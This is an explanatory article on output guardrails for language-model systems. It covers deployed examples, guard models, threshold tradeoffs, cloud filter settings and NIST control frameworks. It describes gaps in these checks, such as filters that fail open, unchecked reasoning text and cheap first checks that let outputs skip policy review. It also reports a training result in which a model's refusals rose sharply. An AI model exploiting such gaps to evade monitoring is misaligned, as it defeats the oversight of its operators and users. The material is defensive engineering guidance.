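# Guardrails on AI outputs: how security and risk frameworks define and place controls applied after generation

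## What a control on model outputs is

An output control checks or changes what a generative AI model has produced before a person sees it or another program stores it, runs it or passes it on. Most of these models are large language models, which sometimes generate false, private or dangerous text. Companies and public bodies that build products on them therefore put more software, often a second model, between the generated text and its destination. Security standards, AI laws and AI developers' own safety policies call for such controls but differ on what counts as one.

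The delivery company DoorDash runs such a control in the support chatbot for its couriers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. When a courier reports a problem, the software summarizes the conversation, finds similar past cases, and adds the help articles that resolved them to the model's prompt. The model drafts a reply, and the system checks it before the courier sees it. The first check, which takes little computation, measures how closely the draft resembles passages of the articles. If the resemblance is weak, a second language model receives the draft, the articles and the conversation, and assesses whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits what came before and whether it complies with company policy. If a draft fails, the system can generate another or pass the courier to a human agent.

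DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated checker but dropped it because it was too slow and expensive. The cheaper system has a weakness, because a draft that closely matches an article appears, from Jia and colleagues' description, to skip the second model and therefore the policy test. DoorDash still credits the system with cutting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. The post has no figure for good replies that the checks held back.

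### From the prompt to the reader

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, has public documentation for nearly every step between question and answer. The transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers a 2025 test with at most 2,000 users. In May 2026 the team announced in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it was opening the chatbot to everyone with the GOV.UK app.

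An input control first checks the user's question before the model processes it. If pattern matching finds anything in the format of an email address, phone number or card number, the system rejects the question and tells the user. A separate call to a language model, covered in the developer documentation *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, checks whether the question is an attempt to get round the system's rules. If the question passes, the software retrieves relevant passages of guidance, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from them. In this system, Anthropic is the provider, which develops and supplies the model, and the Government Digital Service is the deployer, which builds the model into a product.

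While the model writes, protection comes largely from its training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of declined requests or by rewarding answers that human or AI raters prefer. This training changes the model itself, so a deployer that rents the model cannot readily adjust the result. The bank NatWest, for example, chose not to do any training of its own when it built an assistant to sort fraud reports. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank instead wrote its policies into prompts and filtered the inputs and outputs of third-party models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that later retraining can remove protections inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform persist.

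Some developers attach a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal computations as it generates. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a probe adds little delay and may detect problems that don't appear in the visible text, but it generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

GOV.UK Chat checks its output by waiting for the complete answer, sending it through another model call that applies numbered rules, and showing the user only an answer that passes. Other products stream text to the reader as the model produces it. The Forum notes that a custom-trained classifier can vet a response during generation and stop it immediately. However, the reader may already have seen the beginning, and the classifier must assess the response before it is complete.

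Unlike a check on the prompt, a check on the output does not depend on recognizing what caused the model to misbehave, such as prompt injection, which is text in a prompt or document that makes a model act against its developer's or user's intent. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defense for AI agents, treats the output check as the last enforcement point before the user and notes that it can block a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent.

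Agents complicate the path because they call tools to search databases, send messages or run code, often many times before anyone reads a word. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents built on small models, provides hooks for checks on the input, before a tool call, after a tool call and on the output. The check before a tool call is effectively an output control, since the model generates the arguments of the call as text. The check after the call applies to the tool's result and can remove personal data before the model processes it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes a related distinction between a guard, which examines an output before use, and an execution monitor, which examines each action of a running program and can stop it.

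In most other writing, monitoring means recording and reviewing what a system has done, often after delivery. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for staff to review. Reviewing logs can't retract an answer already delivered, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it can expose patterns that real-time checks missed. Users lose some privacy when the company keeps their conversations.

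### What a check looks for

Content moderation, the most familiar kind of output filtering, looks for material that is harmful to people or that the operator forbids, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for weapons. Different operators forbid different things. For example, GOV.UK Chat's rules exclude political rhetoric, which would be normal from a general-purpose chatbot.

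A different danger arises when the recipient is a program. A browser, database or command shell may execute part of a model's output as instructions, so a line of text that a human reader would skip over can alter a web page or delete records. The danger depends on where the text is sent, and a content moderation filter may miss it because nothing in the text is offensive. The usual remedy is output validation, which tests whether the output has the expected form and content, such as a date where the program expects a date or a command from a short approved list. When the output is code, static analysis tools can scan it for known insecure patterns without running it. The Frontier Model Forum rates these tools as fast and consistent but liable to miss weaknesses that depend on context.

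The third target is confidential data, which includes personal details, business secrets and the hidden instructions that a deployer gives its model. Pattern matching works well for card numbers, because they have a fixed format, but poorly for a sentence that links a named person to an illness. A check that examines only the text also cannot always identify a leak, because it is proper to give a customer's address to that customer but not to anyone else.

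False statements are harder to catch because they can look just like true ones, so the checker needs a source to compare them with. DoorDash uses its help articles, and GOV.UK Chat's evaluators measure whether answers stay within the retrieved guidance. This comparison only tests whether the source supports the reply, so a wrong reply passes if it matches an outdated article. An assistant can also misstate what it can do, for instance by promising a refund it cannot issue. *Persona Guardrail* includes these "hallucinated capabilities" among the outputs to block.

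### What happens to a suspect output

Blocking is the simplest response. In a customer support design published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the assistant withholds an untrustworthy reply and returns a stock apology. Redaction removes only the offending part, such as an account number, and lets the rest through. Rewriting replaces the output with new text. This preserves more of the service than blocking, but if a model does the rewriting, it can introduce new errors.

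Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning for a browser, database or shell with equivalents that the program treats as plain text. A browser can then display an angle bracket without treating it as the start of an HTML tag. Software can encode every output this way without using a classifier to identify suspect ones. But the protection depends on the developer knowing which program will receive the text, since each has its own special characters.

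A system can also send the case to a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), an account of a deployed customer service agent, lists what the human agent sees: the customer's query, the necessary context, the AI's attempted reply, and the evidence behind it. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better but are slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says human oversight is often impractical in chat applications with millions of users. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

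The mildest response is to log the finding and deliver the output anyway. The data company Databricks offers this as a dry-run mode, which records a check's result without enforcing it. This lets a deployer see how often a new check would be triggered before it affects any customers.

### Two kinds of error

A check produces a false positive when it blocks a permitted output and a false negative when it passes a forbidden one. At the extremes Amer and colleagues describe, a guard avoids all false negatives by blocking every output, or all false positives by passing every output, and is useless either way.

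Many checks on model outputs produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which outputs are blocked. Permitted and forbidden outputs can have similar scores. For example, an answer to a nurse's question about overdoses can resemble a dangerous answer. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more forbidden outputs but also blocks more permitted ones. Reducing both missed forbidden outputs and wrongly blocked permitted ones requires a better check, or a combination of checks that make different mistakes.

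Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, advises developers to treat a guardrail as a yes-or-no classifier and to measure its precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that were actually forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the check blocked. Precision can be much lower than recall when forbidden outputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are forbidden and that a check classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It blocks 95 of the forbidden replies, but also 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so recall is 95% and precision is 16%. If raising the threshold for blocking reduces the wrongly blocked replies to 99 but lets 20 forbidden ones through, precision rises to 45% and recall falls to 80%.

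Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's output checks identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy on a test set that paired customer messages with good and bad responses. A single accuracy figure like this does not show how many good replies the checks would block in use. That number also depends on how the errors divide between good replies blocked and bad replies missed, and on how common bad replies are in real conversations.

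Which error is worse depends on the setting. The GOV.UK Chat team added its output check in 2024, after adversarial testing exposed problems that the team did not expect to fix by rewording the model's instructions. Its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), singles out false positives because they would restrict what the service could do, and treats bad answers that the check misses as tolerable "in a closed pilot". That balance would be harder to defend in a service open to the public.

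### Two meanings of "guardrail"

The term "guardrail" can mean software that inspects a model's inputs or outputs while the system is running and can intervene. It can also mean a duty that an organization accepts or has to meet, such as giving named people the authority to suspend a system.

The word "guardrail" is used more loosely than these two sentences suggest. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) defines a guardrail as a set of rules and checks meant to keep outputs accurate, appropriate and in line with user expectations. The US standards agency NIST, in a June 2026 announcement of a mathematical proof about AI security, also applies the word to a model's own refusals. DoorDash's engineers have used it both for the live filter described above and, in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for tests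 that a new version must pass before release. A supplier that promises "guardrails" may therefore mean a filter, trained refusals, a pre-release test or a committee.

### Frameworks and kinds of evidence

A framework is a published document, voluntary or binding, that tells organizations how to manage AI risk or security. Control catalogs list safeguards that an organization can adopt and an auditor can verify. Risk lists name the weaknesses that their compilers consider most serious and give advice on each. A threat knowledge base catalogs attackers' techniques and may pair them with countermeasures. Laws impose duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The company policies of leading AI developers are often what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls frontier AI safety frameworks, which are commitments to apply particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability.

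These documents classify controls differently, and even a single classification can separate closely related controls. Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* puts input and output filtering under model safety engineering, but it puts content filtering under content safety controls, along with watermarks for synthetic media. The number of frameworks that require output controls therefore depends on which definition one uses.

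The text of a framework shows what it requires and of whom, but not whether the required control works. Mathematical proofs address what is possible in principle. The NIST proof, by Apostol Vassilev, shows that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, but not how often a given set fails in practice. Controlled tests measure failure rates, but only for the examples and attackers the testers chose. Incident records come from actual use and attacks, but they are limited to failures that someone noticed and disclosed, and they seldom include the number of outputs that passed without trouble.

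## How output checks work in published tools

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, sorts the checks on a chatbot into five kinds of "rail" according to where they act. Input rails screen the user's message, or mask personal data in it, before the model receives it. Dialog rails steer the conversation. The toolkit reduces each message to a standard statement of what the user wants, and the developer's rules determine what may happen next. Retrieval rails filter the passages the software fetches for the model to use. Execution rails inspect calls to outside tools, including their arguments and results. Output rails filter, edit or block the reply.

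Of these, only output rails and the argument checks in execution rails act on what the model has generated. But NVIDIA describes guardrails in general as ways of controlling a model's output, and its examples include following a set dialog path. In that broad sense, a check on the user's question also controls the output, because it affects what the model writes.

Microsoft has also changed its terminology. In Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, it defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to check for it and what action to take. Checks can run on the user's input, a tool call, a tool's response and the final output. Microsoft previously called this system "content filtering", according to its *Guardrail annotations (classic)*.

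### Patterns, schemas and encoding

The simplest checks look for text with a known form. A regular expression, or regex, describes a text pattern that a program can search for quickly. For payment cards, the pattern might be 13 to 19 digits with optional spaces. The program can then apply the Luhn test, a calculation on the digits that valid card numbers pass and about nine in ten random numbers fail. If a number passes, the program masks it or rejects the whole reply.

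Names don't follow a fixed pattern, so software usually finds them by named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organization or none of these. The model uses the neighboring words, so it can label "Jordan" as a person in "Jordan wants a refund" and as a place in "flights to Jordan". The deployer chooses which of these categories to mask.

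Commercial filters often combine machine learning with pattern matching. Amazon Web Services' *Create your guardrail*, which documents Bedrock Guardrails, describes a filter that uses machine learning to recognize personal data from its context and also accepts the deployer's own regexes. A separate word filter blocks exact words and phrases, such as competitors' names. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes two versions of its filter for sensitive data. The basic version looks for six kinds of data, including card numbers, US social security numbers and Google Cloud credentials, and can only report what it finds. Deployers need to set up the advanced version to mask data or look for other kinds.

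Schema validation can check the form of output that another program will use. A schema is a machine-readable description of the data that the program accepts. For example, an assistant might issue refunds by generating a short record with an order number, an amount and a reason. The validator first tries to parse the text as a record, then tests whether all three fields are present, the order number has eight digits, the amount is between $0 and $50, and the reason comes from an approved list. If a test fails, the application can stop, or return the error to the model and ask for another attempt. In NeMo Guardrails, this kind of check belongs with the execution rails. It does not check whether the customer deserves the refund, so a well-formed request for the wrong order passes.

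Output encoding has to match the place where the text will go. In the body of a web page, the encoder turns `<` into `&lt;`. Inside a web address the same character becomes `%3C`, and inside a JavaScript string it can become `\u003C`. Context-aware encoding software tracks where the text is going and applies the matching rule. For databases, developers usually send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as part of a command. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not list encoding among the filters in their guardrail products, so a deployer using one of these products still has to encode outputs in its own application.

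### Guard models since Llama Guard

Patterns don't work well against threats or dangerous advice, because people can phrase them in endless ways. In December 2023, Meta released an open guard model for this purpose. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes how the company further trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to classify both prompts and responses. The training set had just 13,997 examples, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models.

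A developer gives Llama Guard a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names any violated categories. The probability of "unsafe" as its first word can serve as a score. The *Llama Guard* paper presents the category list as something a deployer can replace without retraining the model. *TRACE*, however, lists all the Llama Guard models as lacking support for custom categories. The two papers may use different standards, since a model can accept a new list without following it reliably.

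Later guard models mostly kept this design and changed the categories. Llama Guard 3 has 14, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as aligned with the taxonomy of the industry consortium MLCommons. Google's ShieldGemma has four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. The list in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also includes commercial secrets and malicious code. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) points out that models with such different taxonomies can't be compared directly on a test built around one of them. It adds that current guards typically need a graphics processor to respond quickly, and take on the order of seconds on a CPU.

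Some newer guards reason about a policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, labels content under whatever policy the user supplies, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). *Opir* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B has a fast classification mode and a slower mode that writes out its reasoning for custom policies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a newer guard that checks only input prompts, not outputs.

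Another weakness is that a yes-or-no label hides disagreement about what is harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a third label, "controversial". To create training examples for it, the team trained a stricter and a looser classifier and applied the label wherever the two gave different answers. A deployer can run the finished guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. Strict mode matched the labels better in one public test set and loose mode did in another, because the people who built the sets used different standards for what counts as harmful.

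A guard model rates whether a reply is safe, not whether it is useful. As a result, when the Qwen team trained a small chat model with its guard's verdict as the only reward, the model's refusal rate on a test of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing brought the rate down to 5.3%, while the responses remained much safer than before the training.

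### From score to decision

Suppose a bookshop's assistant has a filter for violent content that scores each reply from 0 to 1. The table shows three replies with invented scores and the result at two thresholds.

| Reply | Should it pass? | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to come to the customer's home | No | 0.94 | Blocked | Blocked |
| A summary of the murder in a crime novel | Yes | 0.66 | Delivered | Blocked |
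| A polite suggestion to rough up a late courier | No | 0.57 | Delivered | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.80, the filter misses the suggestion about the courier, a false negative. At 0.50, it catches the suggestion but also blocks the plot summary, a false positive. No threshold classifies all three texts correctly, because the harmless summary scores higher than the harmful suggestion.

Cloud services usually replace the number with a few named levels, but the same name can mean opposite things in different services. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the filter rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The deployer then picks a filter strength. "High" strength is the strictest and blocks everything rated low or above, while "low" strength blocks only what the filter rates high. In Google Cloud's Model Armor, "high"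 is the most permissive setting, because it flags only content that the filter rates as almost certainly harmful. A deployer that moves from Bedrock to Model Armor and keeps every filter on "high" therefore switches from the strictest setting to the most permissive.

Microsoft's levels rate how severe the content is, whereas AWS and Google Cloud rate how confident the filter is. A clear but mild insult can therefore get a high confidence rating but a low severity rating. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* states that the default threshold, medium, blocks content of medium or high severity and passes the rest. Microsoft's current overview confusingly labels the low threshold "least restrictive", although it flags the most content.

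François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that Azure's moderation service and GPT-4 do not give developers probability scores. Without these scores, an outside tester cannot work out how precision and recall change across the full range of thresholds.

One threshold rarely suits every risk. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for models that handle text and images, calibrates a separate threshold for each category of harm and sets different thresholds for queries and responses. Google Cloud also advises separate settings for prompts and responses, because input filters mainly detect attacks and output filters mainly detect leaks and harmful text. For new deployments, it suggests the "high" level for hate speech and harassment and the stricter "medium" level for prompt injection.

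### Judging an answer with its question and sources

A general-purpose language model can also judge outputs without special training. The application sends it a prompt containing the policy, the user's question and the draft answer, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. GOV.UK Chat's check against numbered rules works roughly this way. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a judge that returns a reason and a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The application compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. The reason helps staff understand the decision later, but generating it takes time. Because the verdict is itself model output, the application has to validate its format and needs a rule for verdicts it cannot read.

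A judge often needs to see the user's question as well as the answer, because whether the answer is safe can depend on the question. "Yes, that amount is fine" is harmless if the user asked about salt in a stew, but could be fatal if they asked about a toddler's medicine. Seeing the question and answer together also lets a judge apply rules like one in *CourtGuard*, which labels an exchange unsafe if the prompt is harmful and the response complies. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, separately judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

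The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that designers differ on how much to leave to the output check. Some let a borderline question through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others block it even if the answer might have been harmless. Letting the question through makes sense only if something reliable checks the answer. Model Armor is limited in this role because, according to Google Cloud, it inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no record of the conversation.

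A check for false statements tests whether source passages support the answer, as DoorDash's does with its help articles. Bedrock's version, which AWS calls a contextual grounding check, also tests whether the answer is relevant to the question. An answer can pass one test and fail the other, as when a chatbot correctly quotes the returns policy to a customer who asked about opening hours. The deployer has to supply the passages in a form that the checker can use, so the check doesn't help a chatbot that answers from the model's general knowledge.

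AWS also offers automated reasoning checks, which test whether an answer complies with logical rules. The deployer writes these rules in ordinary language, for example that a chatbot may recommend only products in stock. According to the software company Redpanda, whose platform connects to Bedrock, the checks report violations but never block the answer. A deployer that wants to block such answers therefore has to write that step itself.

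Checks for copied material also work by comparison, but against a collection of known texts. Microsoft's filter looks for song lyrics, recipes, articles and source code from public repositories. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a deployer may need to use the code filter to qualify for the Customer Copyright Commitment, the company's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims. Microsoft advises deployers who only flag copied code to display the source's web address next to the code.

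### Checking text as it streams

A check on the complete answer has the most text to examine, but holding the answer until the check finishes makes the user wait. The security company F5 documents a product that collects the entire response and scans it before releasing it, even when the application has asked for a stream. Portkey, whose software routes requests between applications and models, instead streams the whole answer to the application and sends the verdict afterwards, by which time the user may have read everything.

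Most products fall in between and check output in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists the NeMo Guardrails defaults as 200 tokens per chunk, with 50 carried over from the previous chunk. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters in English. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400, so a sentence that crosses the boundary is more likely to be checked whole. Smaller chunks get text to the user sooner but require more checks. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval between checks of only 50 characters, or eight or nine words.

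Whether a tool checks text before or after delivering it matters more than chunk size, and the defaults differ. By default, NeMo Guardrails sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream stops with an error, but the user already has the text. Bedrock by default holds each chunk until it passes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. A deployer can switch to an asynchronous mode, which delivers text immediately and checks it in the background. Bedrock cannot mask personal data in that mode, presumably because the data may already be on the user's screen.

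Azure also holds text back by default, but it offers an asynchronous mode. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that in this mode a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications add their own safeguards, such as removing text the user has already seen, and warns that material flagged late may not be covered by its copyright commitment. The asynchronous mode can save little time, since Microsoft estimates that guardrail processing adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where checks run.

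Checking every token cuts the delay further, but means judging unfinished text. An output that has reached "I could kill", for example, may continue with "for a coffee". *SentGuard* (2026) argues that token-by-token checks give unstable verdicts and frequent false positives, and proposes checking each sentence as the model completes it. Many well-known guards lack token-level moderation, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard and ShieldGemma (*Predict, Don't React*, 2026).

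The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a version of the guard with one component that classifies the user's prompt and another that classifies each token of the reply. To train it, the Qwen team had to find the point at which an unsafe reply becomes unsafe, but each training example had only one label for the whole reply. The team cut each reply off after every token and had several language models continue the text. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the team flagged the cut-off text as possibly unsafe. Because a model can continue harmless text with harmful content, a judge model also assessed the cut-off text alone, without guessing how it would continue. The team treated the reply as becoming unsafe at the first token where both tests gave an unsafe result.

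Fast and slow checks can also work together. One version of *PGuard* scores each token using the same internal computation that the main model uses to predict the next one. It sends only the text that this check flags to a separate reasoning model for review. As with DoorDash's two-step check, a bad output that passes the fast check never reaches the slow one.

### Three cloud services compared

According to François and colleagues, open models usually come without filters, while most closed models that companies offer over the internet include some checks on input and output. The large cloud companies also sell such checks as products that deployers can configure.

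| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Azure guardrails | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in replies | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| Other checks on replies | Denied topics, word lists, personal data, grounding, logical rules | Personal data, grounding, copied text and code | Personal data, credentials, malicious links, prompt injection |
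| On by default | Nothing until the deployer creates a guardrail | The four harm categories at medium severity, copied text and code | The filter for child sexual abuse material |
| The "high" setting | Strictest | Most permissive | Most permissive |

With Bedrock, the deployer must create a guardrail with at least one filter and refer to it when calling a model. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service then evaluates the prompt against all the chosen filters in parallel. If a filter blocks the prompt, the user gets a preset message. Otherwise, the service evaluates the model's response and either returns it unchanged, masks the sensitive parts or substitutes another preset message. The deployer pays for generating the response even when a filter blocks it, so blocking a bad request at the input is cheaper.

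The response filters have gaps that a deployer could easily overlook. Bedrock's content filters do not cover a model's reasoning text, whereas the Qwen team deliberately trained its guard on such text. AWS also warns that if the deployer has turned on logging of model calls, blocked content appears unmasked in Bedrock's logs, so anyone with access to them can read a medical detail that the filter kept from the user.

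Azure has more protection on by default. Microsoft applies its default policy to all Azure OpenAI models except the speech model Whisper. For text models, the policy covers the harm categories and copied material in the table. Any deployer can change the severity thresholds, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the harm filters off. The grounding check is off by default, according to Microsoft, and works only if the deployer supplies the documents.

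An agent on Foundry inherits the guardrail of its underlying model unless the deployer assigns another, which then replaces the model's guardrail completely. In an example from Microsoft, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's messages and the final output but has no control for tool calls, so the service doesn't scan them, even if the model's own guardrail would.

Model Armor can protect models on other companies' clouds as well as Google's. The deployer creates a template with the filters and confidence levels it wants, and an organization can set minimum requirements that every template in a project must meet. Google Cloud recommends starting in a mode that only logs violations and switching to blocking mode after studying the results. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the application or service that called it has to withhold the text. The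 Model Armor overview lists no check of answers against source documents, so a deployer who wants to catch false statements needs another tool.

All three services rely on models that the cloud company runs and can change. AWS updates its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing them, since an update could alter which replies get through. François and colleagues see such unexpected changes as a reason to prefer open tools, which developers can keep unchanged.

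A check can also fail to run. Microsoft says that if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the service delivers the answer unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. An application that ignores this message will treat the answer as checked. By contrast, MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has its own link to Azure's checks that rejects the request by default if the check fails. Connecting software can also change what a check covers. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which links the company's gateway to Bedrock Guardrails, inspects only the input by default, so Bedrock does not check outputs at that gateway unless the deployer changes the setting.

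## Output controls in US government frameworks

US government security guidance included a check on program outputs years before companies began selling filters for chatbots. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, catalogs safeguards against threats ranging from hostile attacks to human error. Federal agencies select controls from it to protect their computer systems, and other organizations can use it too. The output check is control SI-15, Information Output Filtering, which belongs to the System and Information Integrity (SI) family.

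An organization that adopts SI-15 lists the programs it wants to cover and validates their output to "ensure that the information is consistent with the expected content", according to the current wording in *SI-15*, an entry in the space-security database SPARTA. The control therefore covers the organization's chatbot only if the organization lists it.

NIST wrote SI-15 with ordinary software in mind. Its explanation of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings*, cites SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data. Suppose a clinic's web page normally shows one patient's next appointment, and such an attack makes the database return every patient's. A filter under SI-15 would detect the unexpected records without needing to recognize the attack, stop the page from displaying them and alert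 the clinic's monitoring tools.

SI-10, Information Input Validation, applies earlier than SI-15. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* gives NIST's explanation, which describes programs that build commands or queries from text supplied by an attacker. If a program does not encode the text properly, the component that receives it may treat data as instructions. The remedy is to screen the text before it reaches that component. At the clinic, SI-10 would reject the malicious text in the search box, and SI-15 would catch the result if SI-10 failed.

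Language models blur this distinction because the text they generate is often the input to another program. If an assistant writes a database query, a check on that query is both an output check on the model and an input check for the database. Much of what software developers call output validation and output encoding therefore fits SI-10 better than SI-15, even though it happens after generation, and an auditor who looked only for SI-15 could miss it.

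The phrase "expected content" is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to the clinic's page, which should show one appointment for one patient. A chatbot's operator cannot specify answers that precisely but can set conditions, such as that an answer must contain no card numbers and must agree with a source document. SI-15 allows such conditions but does not explain how to choose them.

Organizations have had less reason to adopt SI-15 than SI-10. NIST publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The compliance website STIGViewer lists SI-10 in the moderate and high baselines. The software company VMware gives SI-15 the priority code P0 and concludes that moderate-impact systems do not need it, though its compliance documentation uses the catalog's older Revision 4 wording.

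### Adapting the catalog to AI

NIST is developing a series of overlays for applying SP 800-53 to AI. An overlay adapts the catalog to a particular technology or setting by selecting controls, adjusting their wording, adding advice and filling in blanks such as SI-15's list of programs. NIST describes the overlays as an optional starting point for organizations.

The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, attributes the change to an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The planned overlays still cover ordinary chatbots and predictive models, so the new name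 does not signal a focus on more advanced systems. "SI" now has two meanings in the project, because in SI-15 it still stands for System and Information Integrity.

The most developed part of the project is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, which produces forecasts or scores. Its two examples are forecasting equipment failures from sensor data and screening résumés. The outline has sample text for 11 controls and names nearly 50 more as candidates. SI-10 and SI-15 are among the candidates, but the outline gives no advice on how to apply them to a model.

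SI-15 should be fairly easy to apply to these examples. A failure forecast might consist of a machine's number and a probability between 0 and 1, so a simple program could reject any other output before it triggered an automatic work order. SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures, is also a candidate. It could matter for output filters because they can fail, and Azure, for example, delivers answers unfiltered when that happens.

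The sample text mostly treats outputs as a way for secrets to leak. Under SC-07(10), a control on exfiltration, the organization protects a deployed model so that people cannot extract its algorithms or training data by using the application. Under SI-04(02), a control on system monitoring, automated tools alert staff to activity outside the normal range of the model's responses, which may mean that someone is probing the model.

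This emphasis follows from NIST's method. To build an overlay, NIST takes the attacks in its own taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, maps them to controls in SP 800-53, and identifies the controls an organization should already have because they are in the moderate baseline. It then tailors controls to the use case. The taxonomy excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. An overlay built this way may therefore do little to prevent a chatbot from giving false answers to users who aren't attacking it.

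NIST is behind its original schedule. It first planned to issue a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first two documents, a general introduction (IR 8605) and the predictive AI overlay (IR 8605A), to the quarter from April to June 2026. The project page, which NIST updated on October 20, lists nothing later than the outline. The overlays for generative AI (IR 8605B), AI developers (IR 8605C) and agents (IR 8605D) come after these, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, an agency that wants to apply SI-15 to a chatbot has to decide for itself how to interpret the control.

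### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's most detailed published advice on generated content is in a different series, which covers AI risk in general, not only security. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) is a voluntary companion to the agency's general framework for AI risk. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions under four functions: govern (GV), map (MP), measure (MS) and manage (MG). NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses.

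The table lists the actions that most directly concern filtering, moderating or reviewing outputs, and shortens some of NIST's risk names. "Confabulation" is NIST's word for hallucination, and "information integrity" concerns whether people can trust and trace information. "Human-AI configuration" covers problems in how people work with a system, such as relying on it too much. "Value chain" refers to components from other suppliers, and "CBRN" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

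| Action | What NIST suggests | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| MG-3.2-005 | Filter harmful, false, illegal, violent or inappropriate content | Information integrity, bias, dangerous content, abusive content |
| MG-3.2-008 | Use human moderators where appropriate, including where models perform poorly | Human-AI configuration |
| MG-3.1-001 | Apply controls such as input and output filters to third-party AI | Value chain, intellectual property |
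| MG-3.1-004 | Prevent, flag or otherwise respond to outputs that reproduce training data | Intellectual property, CBRN |
| MS-2.2-002 | Consider privacy filters on outputs as part of documenting data about content's origin | Data privacy, human-AI configuration, information integrity, information security, dangerous content |
| MP-4.1-009 | Detect personal or sensitive data in outputs | Data privacy |
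| MP-4.1-001 | Monitor outputs periodically for privacy risks and deal with any exposure | Data privacy |
| MG-2.2-001 | Test outputs against the organization's guidelines and risk tolerance | CBRN, abusive content, bias, dangerous content |
| MG-2.2-005 | Analyze outputs for harmful content, misinformation, weapons information and non-consensual intimate images | CBRN, abusive content, bias, dangerous content |
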